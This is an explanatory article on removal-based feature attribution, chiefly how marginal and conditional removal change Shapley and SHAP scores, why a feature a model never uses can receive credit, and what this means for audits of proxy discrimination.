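# Replacing removed features with plausible values: generative infilling and learned surrogates in model explanation

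## What it means to remove a feature from a model's input

Feature attribution methods explain the predictions of machine-learning models. A model takes inputs called features, such as a loan applicant's age and income or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a number, such as an expected salary or the probability of a disease. An attribution method scores each feature for its part in that number. Many of these methods treat some features as unknown, run the model again, and measure how much the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 published removal-based methods, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. They found that any such method is defined by how it removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises the results.

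Most trained models have no way to leave an input blank. A formula that multiplies years of experience by a coefficient needs a number to multiply. Entering zero doesn't leave the input blank, because it means that the person has no experience. Removing a feature from such a model therefore means choosing what to put in its place.

A few models accept inputs with missing values. One is TabPFN, a pre-trained neural network for tables, which *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses to explain other models. A developer can also train a model on data with missing values from the start, but this doesn't help someone explain an existing model. Another option is to retrain the model without the feature. Doing this for every subset of ten features takes 1,024 models, and Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate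 Shapley value feature attributions*, object that the retrained models have no real connection to the one being explained. Most methods therefore leave the model unchanged and fill in the missing values.

### Three rules for filling the gap

Let $f$ be the model and $x$ the input to explain. A coalition $S$, a term from game theory for a group of cooperating players, is the set of features that keep their observed values while the rest are removed. The value function $v(S)$ represents the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. When every feature is known, $v(S)$ is the prediction $f(x)$. For smaller coalitions, it depends on the values that replace the removed features, and three rules for choosing them are most common.

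| Rule | $v(S)$ | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | $f(x_S, b_{\text{rest}})$ | One constant filler $b$, such as zero, the mean or grey pixels |
| Marginal removal | $E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})]$ | Values drawn from the data, ignoring the kept features |
| Conditional removal | $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | Values drawn from the data, given the kept features |

Lower-case $x$ is the particular input, capital $X$ is a random draw from the data, and $E$ is an average over such draws. The last two formulas differ only in the vertical bar, which restricts the average to cases that agree with what is already known.

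A small invented example shows how much that matters. A model predicts salary, in thousands of dollars, from age and work experience. It starts at 10 and adds 0.4 per year of age, 1 per year of experience, and another 9 for anyone with at least 20 years of experience. The data contain three equally common groups: 25-year-olds with 3 years of experience, 40-year-olds with 18, and 55-year-olds with 30. For a 25-year-old, the model's output is 23. We now keep the age and remove the experience.

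$v(S)$ is 20 with a baseline of zero and 37 with the mean experience, 17 years, as the baseline. Marginal removal averages the model's outputs for the 25-year-old over all three experience values. Those outputs are 23, 38 and 59, so $v(S)$ is 40. Conditional removal uses only the experience that 25-year-olds actually have, which is 3 years, so $v(S)$ is 23.

One of the three numbers behind the marginal answer is for a 25-year-old with 30 years of work experience, which is impossible. An input like this, which combines values from two different records, is called a splice. The data manifold is the region of input space where real data lie, and inputs outside it are off-manifold. Here the manifold is a narrow band along which experience rises with age. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) explain that if a few hidden causes generate many features,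 real inputs can vary in only a few directions, and a splice generally breaks the constraints that tie the features together. Their example is an image that keeps some pixels of a handwritten digit and takes the rest from random other digits, so that it no longer looks like a digit.

Nobody has checked how the model behaves on off-manifold inputs. The toy salary formula behaves predictably for the impossible 25-year-old, but a neural network has had no training examples near that point, so its output could be almost anything. That output still goes into the average with full weight.

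Fixed baselines can also produce inputs off the manifold, and the choice of baseline is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues compare two encodings of gender in a linear model that also uses height and weight. With a zero baseline, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, though the two models make identical predictions. Using the mean as the baseline makes the attributions agree, but the replacement value is then half male and half female. In images, a pixel that happens to match the baseline gets zero attribution, because replacing it changes nothing. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring part of a photograph, another common choice, doesn't fully remove that part, since the blurred patch still depends on the original pixels and something as large as a mountain remains visible.

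Marginal removal avoids relying on a single baseline by averaging the fixed-baseline formula over many baselines drawn from the data. Computing it takes only a sample of rows and repeated runs of the model. Some methods draw each removed feature separately, which also breaks the links among the removed features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that this makes the off-manifold problem worse, though the analysts in the paper rated this variant the clearest.

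The literature often calls marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational". In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal removal on causal grounds, but the intervention they mean is a change to the numbers that enter the program. Setting the age field to 25 leaves the experience field free to take any value it takes in the data. The name "interventional" can mislead because the result doesn't show what would happen if a real person's age or experience changed.

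Conditional removal avoids creating inputs that describe impossible people, but it requires knowing how the features vary together, and it can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses.

### From outputs to scores

Once $v(S)$ is settled, the simplest score for feature $i$ is the drop from removing it alone. Writing $D$ for the set of all features:

$$v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

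In the salary example, the drop for experience is 3 with the zero baseline, −14 with the mean baseline, −17 with marginal removal and 0 with conditional removal. The model and the person are the same in all four cases, so the differences come only from the choice of filler.

This score takes little computation because it needs only one reduced coalition per feature, but it is misleading when features can substitute for each other. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two alarms is on and 0 otherwise, and both are on. With "off" as the baseline, removing either alarm alone doesn't change the output, so both score 0 and the scores don't account for the output of 1.

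The Shapley value deals with this by looking at every coalition. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Start with no features known, add them one at a time, and note how much $v$ changes when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders in which the features can be added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

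Here $d$ is the number of features and $|S|$ is the number in the coalition. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Each of the two alarms gets one half, because it makes the whole difference only when it comes first, which happens in half of the orders.

A calculation with two independent features shows the formula at work. Janzing and colleagues discuss a model that adds two inputs, each of which is either 1 or 2. Let the first be 2 in half of all cases and the second be 2 in a fifth of them, so that their means are 1.5 and 1.2, and explain the input (2, 2). Since the features are independent, knowing one says nothing about the other, and marginal and conditional removal agree. The four values are:

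- nothing known: 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7
- only the first known: 2 + 1.2 = 3.2
- only the second known: 1.5 + 2 = 3.5
- both known: 2 + 2 = 4

The first feature adds 0.5 whether it comes first (3.2 − 2.7) or second (4 − 3.5), so its Shapley value is 0.5. The same steps give the second feature 0.8. The two values sum to 1.3, the difference between the prediction of 4 and the average output of 2.7.

Some readers have found it strange that inputs a model treats identically can receive different scores. Janzing and colleagues answer that the second feature's value lies farther from its mean and so explains more of the departure from the average. That seems right, since the question was about that departure.

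Order matters when the model multiplies the two inputs instead. The four values become 1.8, 2.4, 3 and 4. The first feature adds 0.6 when it comes first and 1.0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.8. The second feature's is 1.4. These sum to 2.2, again the full distance from average to prediction. The single-feature drops are 1.0 and 1.6, which sum to 2.6 because both include the interaction.

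This adding-up property is called efficiency. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies efficiency and a few other properties, such as equal scores for features that make equal contributions to every coalition. This uniqueness holds only for a given $v$. As Chen and colleagues point out, the Shapley values for every removal rule satisfy the same axioms relative to their own $v$, so the theorem does not determine which filler to use. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ coalitions, over a million for 20 features, so practical methods sample.

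Two measures of a classifier's output often appear alongside these scores. The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$. It is 0 at 50% and stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger change in log-odds than going from 50% to 60%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, measures how far one set of class probabilities $q$ is from another set $p$, and is zero only when they are identical.

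### What SHAP defines and what it computes

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) simulated a missing feature by averaging the model's prediction over the values the feature could take. The best-known version of this approach now comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation, $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, then simplified it for computation. If the features are independent, the conditional expectation reduces to the marginal formula. If the model is also linear, the average output equals the output at the average input, so the marginal formula reduces to a fixed baseline at the mean. In the salary example, where neither assumption holds, $v(S)$ is 23 with the conditional expectation, 40 with the marginal formula and 37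 with the mean baseline.

The SHAP software followed the simplified formula. According to its documentation, KernelExplainer, which works with any model, fills removed features with values from a background dataset that the user supplies. A single row of zeros gives a zero baseline, and a sample of the training data gives marginal removal. TreeExplainer, which is for models built from decision trees, uses marginal removal when the user supplies background data. Otherwise it follows the tree's branches, weighting each by how many training examples went down it.

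Researchers disagree about what that second option computes. Covert and colleagues call it a rough approximation to conditional removal. Frye and colleagues tested it on survey data about drug use, with so few features that they could compute the conditional answer directly, and found that it tracked the marginal answer instead. They tested only one dataset, but the result is reason enough not to report the tree option as conditional.

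Readers can't tell from a chart labelled "SHAP values" which removal rule produced it, and recent papers use different conventions. Olsen and Christensen call the conditional version standard. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) uses the marginal version and notes that the conditional version requires estimating high-dimensional conditional distributions.

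The main practical obstacle to conditional removal is that it needs the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, which nobody has outside of synthetic examples. Marginal removal needs only rows of data. Averaging over rows that match the known features soon fails because too few rows match. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a person is 5.879 feet tall, and hardly anyone else in the data has exactly that height, so the average may cover only that person. Accepting near matches helps when one or two features are known, but it helps less as the coalition of known features grows. Each coalition also requires estimating a separate distribution.

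The distribution therefore has to be learned, and there are two approaches. One trains a generative model, here called an infiller, to propose values for the removed features. The explainer then runs the original model on many proposals and averages the outputs. The other trains a second model, a surrogate, to predict the original model's output from the known features alone. This works because the conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error. In both cases the explanation depends on an estimate, and the software seldom reports how uncertain that estimate is. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), neither shapr nor xplainfi, two packages that implement conditional removal, provides confidence intervals with established guarantees for the conditional importances it returns.

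## Why a feature the model never uses can receive credit

Under conditional removal, a feature can receive credit even if it doesn't appear in the model's formula. Janzing and colleagues demonstrate this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal frequency, and the two features always match in the data. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two Shapley values must add up to 0.5.

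| Known features | $v(S)$, conditional removal | $v(S)$, marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The rules disagree only when $x_2$ alone is known. Conditional removal averages over cases where $x_2$ is 1, and in all of them $x_1$ is also 1, so the expected output is 1. Marginal removal still draws $x_1$ as 0 half the time, so the expected output stays at 0.5.

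With two features, the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over two orders. Under conditional removal, $x_2$ adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The same holds for $x_1$. Under marginal removal, $x_2$ adds nothing in either order, and $x_1$ gets the full 0.5.

The unused feature can receive credit even if the two features don't always agree. Suppose they agree in 90% of cases. When $x_2$ is 1, $x_1$ is 1 with probability 0.9, so $v$ for $x_2$ alone is 0.9. The unused feature adds 0.4 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its average credit is 0.2. The used feature adds 0.5 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, so its average credit is 0.3. Marginal removal still gives 0.5 to the used feature and 0 to the unused one. If the features agreed only half the time, they would be independent, and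 the two rules would give the same credits.

The unused feature can also receive negative credit. For the input (1, 0), with the same 90% agreement, the value $x_2 = 0$ suggests an output near 0. The conditional values are 0.7 for $x_1$ and −0.2 for $x_2$, although the output is still 1.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for linear models. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and a model that multiplies the first by $\beta_1$ and ignores the second. The conditional Shapley value of the ignored feature is

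$$\phi_2 = \frac{\rho}{2}\,\beta_1 x_2$$

and the used feature's value falls by the same amount, from $\beta_1 x_1$ to $\beta_1 x_1 - \frac{\rho}{2}\beta_1 x_2$. The transfer grows with the correlation and with the coefficient of the feature that does the work.

### The axioms hold for v, not for f

This result is consistent with the Shapley axiom that gives zero credit to a player who contributes nothing. The axiom concerns the value function, and it applies to feature $i$ only if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$. In the example, adding $x_2$ to the empty coalition raises $v$ from 0.5 to 1, so $x_2$ contributes to $v$ and the axiom doesn't apply.

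Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trace the confusion to the use of two functions. People want to explain the model $f$, but under conditional removal the function $v$ depends on both the model and the data. They therefore state a dummy property for the model itself, which requires a feature to receive zero credit if changing it never changes $f$, whatever values the other features take. Conditional removal doesn't satisfy this property, but fixed baselines and marginal removal do, because replacing an input the model ignores can't change the output.

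Their practical concern is fairness. A developer might make sure that a model doesn't use a certain feature, but a reviewer who sees credit assigned to that feature could conclude that the model is sensitive to it. They show the effect on a linear model of disease progression in 442 diabetes patients. The fitting procedure kept three of ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional removal still gave credit to the other seven.

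Some of that credit may come from how they estimated it. They averaged the model's output over matching patients, and they note that this method gives every feature equal credit when a patient's values are all unique, whatever the model does. The two-feature example is better evidence because its distribution is known exactly.

"Irrelevant" also has several meanings, which *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates. A feature is functionally irrelevant if the model's formula does not depend on it. It is marginally irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome on its own, and conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information once all the other features are known. If the outcome is the model's output, $x_2$ in the example is functionally and conditionally irrelevant, but not marginally irrelevant, because knowing $x_2$ alone is enough to predict the output.

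The same pattern holds for any feature that a model ignores. The ignored feature adds nothing once all the features the model uses are known, so its Shapley credit comes entirely from coalitions that lack at least one of them. A score of zero also doesn't establish that a feature is irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues note that the axiom holds in only one direction, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

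### The causal argument for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues defend the dummy property by arguing that the inputs cause the program's output, so removing a feature should mean intervening on the inputs.

Suppose a hidden common cause links several features. Observing one of them then changes what we should expect of the others, so the expected output given that observation includes the others' influence too. Setting the field by hand leaves the joint distribution of the other inputs, including the links among them, as it is in the data. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that someone sets instead of observing:

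$$E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})]$$

The right-hand side is marginal removal. The derivation requires only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. It does not require knowing how age, income or blood pressure affect one another in the world.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two rules numerically on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion data. They measured how far each rule's Shapley values fell from the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and the values from marginal removal were closer. But *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) states that this product is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The comparison could hardly have favoured conditional removal, so it adds little to the causal argument.

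Rozenfeld makes the stronger objection that conditional removal treats correlation as causation and is fundamentally unsound. The argument rests on the two-feature case, where the conditional Shapley values equal the average of two causal analyses, one in which the first feature causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. Rozenfeld's conclusion follows if the scores are supposed to describe causes, but defenders of conditional removal want them to describe information.

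### Two models that agree on all real data

Frye and colleagues start from the fact that a model's formula is partly arbitrary. Their argument has four premises:

1. When features constrain one another, many different formulas give the same output on every real input. In the two-feature example, $x_1$, $x_2$ and the average of the two are indistinguishable on the data.
2. Models that agree on all real inputs deserve the same explanation.
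3. Marginal removal doesn't guarantee this, because it also runs the models on splices such as (1, 0), where they differ. It gives scores of 0.5 and 0 for the model $x_1$, and 0 and 0.5 for the model $x_2$.
4. Conditional removal does guarantee it, because it averages outputs only over inputs that can occur. It gives 0.25 to each feature for all three formulas.

They conclude that credit should follow the information a feature carries, which they contrast with the model's "algebraic dependence" on it.

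Another rule besides conditional removal can meet this requirement. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) starts from interventions on the inputs, discards results outside a chosen region of plausible data and rescales the rest. If that region contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), this method also gives the unused feature a credit of 0.25.

No method whose scores add up to the right total can satisfy both the dummy property and the equivalent-models premise, however accurately it estimates those scores. The dummy property requires a score of zero for the second feature in the model $x_1$ and for the first feature in the model $x_2$. The equivalent-models premise requires both models to receive the same explanation, so both features get zero in both models. The scores then sum to 0 instead of 0.5.

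The choice therefore depends on whether models that agree on all real data should get the same explanation. If the model only receives inputs like those in the data, the difference between the formulas never affects a decision. But if the two fields stop agreeing next year, the model $x_1$ and the model $x_2$ will give different outputs, and an engineer tracing a fault needs to know which field the model reads. Giving both models the same explanation seems reasonable for describing past decisions, but much less reasonable for predicting what a model will do after the data change.

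Researchers disagree about whether to use conditional removal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that Janzing and colleagues recommend against it, while Aas, Jullum and Løland favour it for risk management. Chen, Janizek and colleagues advise choosing a removal method according to the purpose of the explanation.

### The Census Income experiment

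Frye and colleagues tested their argument on records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US Census. They trained a neural network on 13 features, including sex, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The network was right 85% of the time.

They then continued training the network, penalising any difference between its outputs for the same person when the sex field was set to one value and then the other. The tuned network had the same test accuracy as the original and made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional values, which they estimated with an infiller, were similar for the two networks.

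A developer could use this procedure to make a biased model look unbiased. This is easy with the census data, because another field nearly determines sex for many people. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) tabulates sex against the field that records each person's relationship to the householder. It counts 19,715 males and 1 female listed as "Husband", and 2,328 females and 3 males listed as "Wife". A network that takes this field as input can often infer sex without reading the sex field.

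Still, the marginal value of zero was correct for the sex field itself, since the penalty had trained the network to ignore it. And 98.5% agreement doesn't prove that the tuned network kept all of the original's dependence on sex. The two networks disagreed on roughly 700 people. If sex had decided only borderline cases in the original network, those could be the people whose predictions changed. The similar conditional values show that the outputs still varied with sex in the data, but some of that variation could come from features such as working hours. The experiment shows that a marginal value of zero doesn't rule out bias, but not that the tuned network used a substitute for sex.

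Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, found that conditional values can be manipulated too. They built a deliberately biased income model on the same census data, then tuned it so that sex counted in the opposite direction on off-manifold inputs. The tuned model's predictions matched the original's on more than 99% of test points, but the marginal credit for sex became negative and the conditional credit, estimated by sampling, fell by more than half.

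This is consistent with the equivalent-models argument, which assumes that the models agree on every real input, but it shows how demanding that assumption is. When the known features form a rare combination, every input that contains them is rare too, so the model's behaviour on a few unusual inputs determines $v(S)$. A developer can alter that behaviour while barely affecting overall accuracy. Part of the fall may also come from the estimator, because Yeh and colleagues limited how far their density estimate could drop, so even implausible inputs kept some weight.

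### Credit for a feature outside the model

A feature can receive conditional credit even if it isn't an input to the model. In their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues used data on 25,535 people from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index (BMI), which is correlated with some of these features.

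Marginal removal gave BMI zero credit. Under conditional removal, the credit depended on which features the explanation included. When it included only the model's four inputs, those four shared the credit. When it also included BMI, BMI received credit and the importance of the other features fell, even though the model and its predictions were the same.

In the two-feature example, $x_1$ gets 0.5 if the explanation lists it alone, but only 0.25 if $x_2$ is listed too. With ten features that always agree, whichever is added first reveals the output, so they share the credit equally and each gets 0.05, even though the model reads only one of them. Anyone who chooses the list can therefore shrink the score of a feature they would rather play down by adding others that closely track it. A conditional explanation should state which features were on the list, and two explanations with different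 lists aren't directly comparable.

### What an audit for proxy discrimination can conclude

Scoring a feature outside the model is useful in an audit. A lender may have removed sex from its model while other inputs still carry information about it. Inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic in this way are called proxies. Conditional removal can give sex a nonzero score, whereas marginal removal always gives it zero. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional removal to detect hidden bias, though they add that correlation analysis can also find proxies.

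The score has a concrete meaning. When sex is the first feature to become known, its contribution is

$$E[f(X) \mid \text{sex}] - E[f(X)]$$

which is the gap between that group's average output and the overall average. When sex comes later, the contribution is the corresponding gap among people who share the features already known. The first gap bears directly on demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires a model's output to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Raskutti and colleagues classify this criterion as marginal irrelevance, and a model can fail it while its formula ignores the attribute completely.

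So the credit is evidence that outputs differ between groups, overall or among otherwise similar people, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. Weerts and colleagues distinguish two things an auditor has to assess. Proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could reconstruct the protected characteristic from a feature, and proxy use is the extent to which that feature drives the predictions. They note that an algorithm could probably infer skin colour from face photographs, but that doesn't mean every model trained on the photographs uses it to anyone's disadvantage. Earlier, *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) also required both elements, formally defining a proxy as a part of the model that influences the output and is statistically associated with the protected attribute.

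Credit computed by conditional removal can mislead an auditor about which features a model uses. Suppose that in the two-feature example $x_1$ is high or low income, $x_2$ is a richer or poorer postcode, and high income matches a richer postcode, or low income a poorer one, 90% of the time. The model uses only income, but conditional removal gives the postcode 0.2 out of a total of 0.5, or 40% of the credit. An auditor who suspects the lender of discriminating by neighbourhood might wrongly take this as confirmation.

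Credit for the protected attribute is also ambiguous. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that estimates qualifications from the vocabulary in application letters. They assume that education affects both vocabulary and religious belief. The model's scores would then differ by religion, and conditional removal could give religion credit. Vocabulary predicts qualifications because of education, so on one legal definition they discuss, this isn't proxy discrimination. It could still be unlawful indirect discrimination. An attribution score isn't enough to determine which category applies, because that depends on why the features are related.

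Weerts and colleagues propose testing whether a model uses a suspected proxy by changing the proxy and running the model again. In the census data, an auditor could change "Husband" to "Wife" and see whether the predicted income changes. This test intervenes on the input, as marginal removal does, and has the same weakness. If the record still lists the person as male, it now describes a male wife, a combination that occurs three times in nearly 49,000 records, and the auditor may learn little from the network's output about how it treats real women. Changing the sex field as well makes the record more plausible but no longer isolates the effect of the relationship field.

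An auditor who wants to know whether outputs differ by sex can start by comparing the groups' average outputs. This comparison requires no learned distribution, and its result doesn't depend on which other features the explanation includes. If there is a gap, the next step is to find inputs that predict sex, alone or in combination, and change them while keeping the rest of the record plausible. Conditional Shapley values can help direct that search, but showing that the model uses a particular proxy requires evidence from changing that input.

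## Deciding whether the explanation should follow the model or the data

An explanation is true to the model if it describes what the function computes from its inputs. It is true to the data if it describes what we can learn about the output from each feature's value, given how features vary together. Chen and colleagues proposed these labels in their 2020 paper. Marginal removal is meant to produce the first kind of explanation and conditional removal the second. Anyone producing an explanation has to choose between them before estimating anything, because estimating one more accurately doesn't help someone who needs the other.

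The recent literature has no agreed default. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the marginal version has become dominant in recent work and in common software, whereas Olsen and Christensen consider the conditional version standard. In September 2026, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* described the choice as unsettled and argued that the two versions measure different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the value function often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation and asks researchers to report which one they used. The choice therefore has to depend on the purpose of the explanation and on what each version gets wrong.

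### Errors that marginal removal can cause

Frye and colleagues built a test with a known right answer. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, one hidden value, 0 or 1, sets all 20 features, apart from some noise. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features take the opposite value from the other fifteen. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual records, separated the outliers from the rest perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five largest scores to the first five features.

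Marginal removal failed to do so in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. Conditional removal had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

Splices cause these errors. Consider an outlier whose first five features are near 1 and whose other fifteen are near 0. If the coalition contains features 6 to 10, a random record supplies the rest. Half of all records have a hidden value of 1, and filling in from one of these gives an input with five features near 0 and fifteen near 1. This input looks like an outlier, although the coalition contains none of the features that make the real record unusual. Frye and colleagues plotted the forest's outputs for such coalitions and found that marginal removal produced many outlier scores, whereas the outputs under conditional removal matched those on real data. Because marginal removal makes $v(S)$ high before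 the five unusual features are added, the explanation gives them too little credit.

The forest does give those spliced records high scores, so the explanation from marginal removal describes the function correctly. But it doesn't help someone who asked why the forest flagged this record, because it names the wrong features.

The test favours conditional removal in two ways. Frye and colleagues sampled from the true distribution instead of having to estimate it. An outlier detector also responds to broken links between features, which marginal removal creates. A model that predicts prices or incomes may be affected less.

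Their other example averages Shapley values over a whole dataset. If $v$ tracks the probability that a model gives to the correct class, these averages add up to the model's accuracy minus an offset for class balance, so each average looks like one feature's share of the accuracy. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, was older or younger than the median age. The network's eight inputs included four weights and three lengths of the animal, all closely correlated. Under marginal removal, one measurement received a large negative value, which would suggest that it made the network less accurate. The values stayed positive under conditional removal.

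A small synthetic dataset shows how this can happen. The two inputs can be read as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment, and the output as the risk of death. Severe cases get more treatment, so in the data intense treatment goes with more deaths. At any given severity, though, more treatment slightly lowers the risk, and the model has learned this. Under marginal removal, treatment's only effect is to lower the predicted risk. On average, that moves the prediction away from the patient's actual outcome, so treatment's value is negative.

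Here the negative number fairly describes the function, since the model does lower its prediction when treatment increases, and is wrong only as a share of accuracy. Conditional values are better suited to measuring shares of accuracy. If a classifier's probabilities are exactly right, conditional $v(S)$ is the probability of the label given the known features, so each feature gets credit for how well it predicts the label. Frye and colleagues checked this on the survey of drug use by retraining a random forest on all 1,024 subsets of its ten features. The average gain in accuracy from adding each feature agreed with the conditional values of the original forest.

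### Loans and leukaemia genes

Chen and colleagues, who advise choosing by purpose, ran an experiment in favour of each rule.

One experiment on marginal removal used a logistic regression trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, once with marginal removal and once with conditional removal, then set to their means one after another, up to ten. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking than under the conditional one.

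The design made this result almost certain. The log-odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so the marginal Shapley value is again the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. This is also how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its mean. Setting a feature to its mean is an intervention on the model's input, so the test favors the rule that computes the effect of such interventions. The experiment still illustrates a practical drawback of conditional removal, which is that changing the features it ranks highest may do little to the output. The result is less informative about real applicants, because they can't change features such as their age.

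Chen and colleagues supported conditional removal with an experiment on gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once with conditional removal and once with marginal removal. At each position, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal ranking.

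This happens because the Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. A dropped gene gets a marginal score of zero even if it is one of the 40, but conditional removal gives it some credit because it is correlated with the gene that the Lasso kept.

Chen and colleagues then tried an Elastic Net, which also penalises squared coefficients and therefore spreads weight over correlated genes. Marginal values identified more of the causal genes with this model than with the Lasso, and did about as well as conditional values had with the Lasso. The gain therefore came from sharing credit among correlated genes, which a researcher can achieve by changing the model instead of the explanation. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net also took only seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

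This alternative is open only to people who can choose their model. A biologist looking for genes to study can switch to an Elastic Net, but an auditor has to explain the model the lender uses.

Sharing credit also raises the scores of genes that merely correlate with a causal gene. The experiment partly obscures this drawback because the 40 causal genes were known, whereas researchers studying real biology have no such list to check against. The simulated response was also a plain sum, and the conditional calculation assumed that gene activity follows a multivariate normal distribution, so the gain could be smaller in more complicated biology.

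### Compromises between the two rules

Several value functions try to keep the model's own logic while avoiding splices. Each of them gives something up.

**ManifoldShap**, the method introduced in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, is marginal removal restricted to inputs in a chosen region $Z$:

$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \mid (x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \in Z]$$

In practice, ManifoldShap requires a classifier that decides whether an input lies in $Z$, which is easier to build than a conditional distribution for every coalition. The model's behavior outside $Z$ cannot affect the scores. Among all rules that average the model's output and have this property, ManifoldShap uses the distribution closest to the one used in marginal removal.

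A drawback is that the scores depend on the boundary chosen for $Z$. Suppose the model returns $x_1$, the two features agree in 90% of cases, and the input is (1, 1). Each matching pair has a probability of 0.45 and each mismatched pair 0.05. If $Z$ contains every pair with a probability above 0.01, the method keeps all four pairs and the unused feature gets 0, as under marginal removal. If the threshold is 0.1, the method drops the mismatched pairs and the unused feature gets 0.25. This is more than the 0.2 it gets under conditional removal, so the method's scores don't always fall between those of marginal and conditional removal.

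A simulation in the same paper measured the trade-off, using two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returned only the first. Marginal removal never gave the unused feature the larger score. ManifoldShap did so for 4% of points, and conditional removal for more than 30%. The researchers then altered the model so that it also responded to the second feature, but only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. Marginal removal now ranked the second feature higher for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap for about 10%. The results for conditional removal count as errors only if it is wrong to credit an unused feature, which defenders of the method deny. That dispute doesn't affect the comparison between marginal removal and ManifoldShap.

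**Joint Baseline Shapley**, from Yeh and colleagues, uses a fixed baseline $b$ but multiplies the model's output by the density $p$ of the data at the same point:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\text{rest}}) \; p(x_S, b_{\text{rest}})$$

An implausible input has a density near zero, so the model's output there gets almost no weight. In Yeh and colleagues' census experiment, the credit for sex fell only slightly with this value function, but by more than half under conditional removal. For an image classifier with 50 classes, the density estimator also trained faster, taking 74 seconds compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate that estimates conditional removal.

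But the scores now explain $f$ times $p$ instead of $f$. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* gives an example with two independent, normally distributed features and the model $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model. The product depends only on $x_2$, so $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, gets no credit.

Yeh and colleagues' image results fit this criticism. When they deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, the product of output and density fell faster than with an ordinary fixed baseline, but the model's output alone fell more slowly. The method might suit someone who wants to know what makes an input both typical and highly scored, but most questions about a model don't concern how typical the input is.

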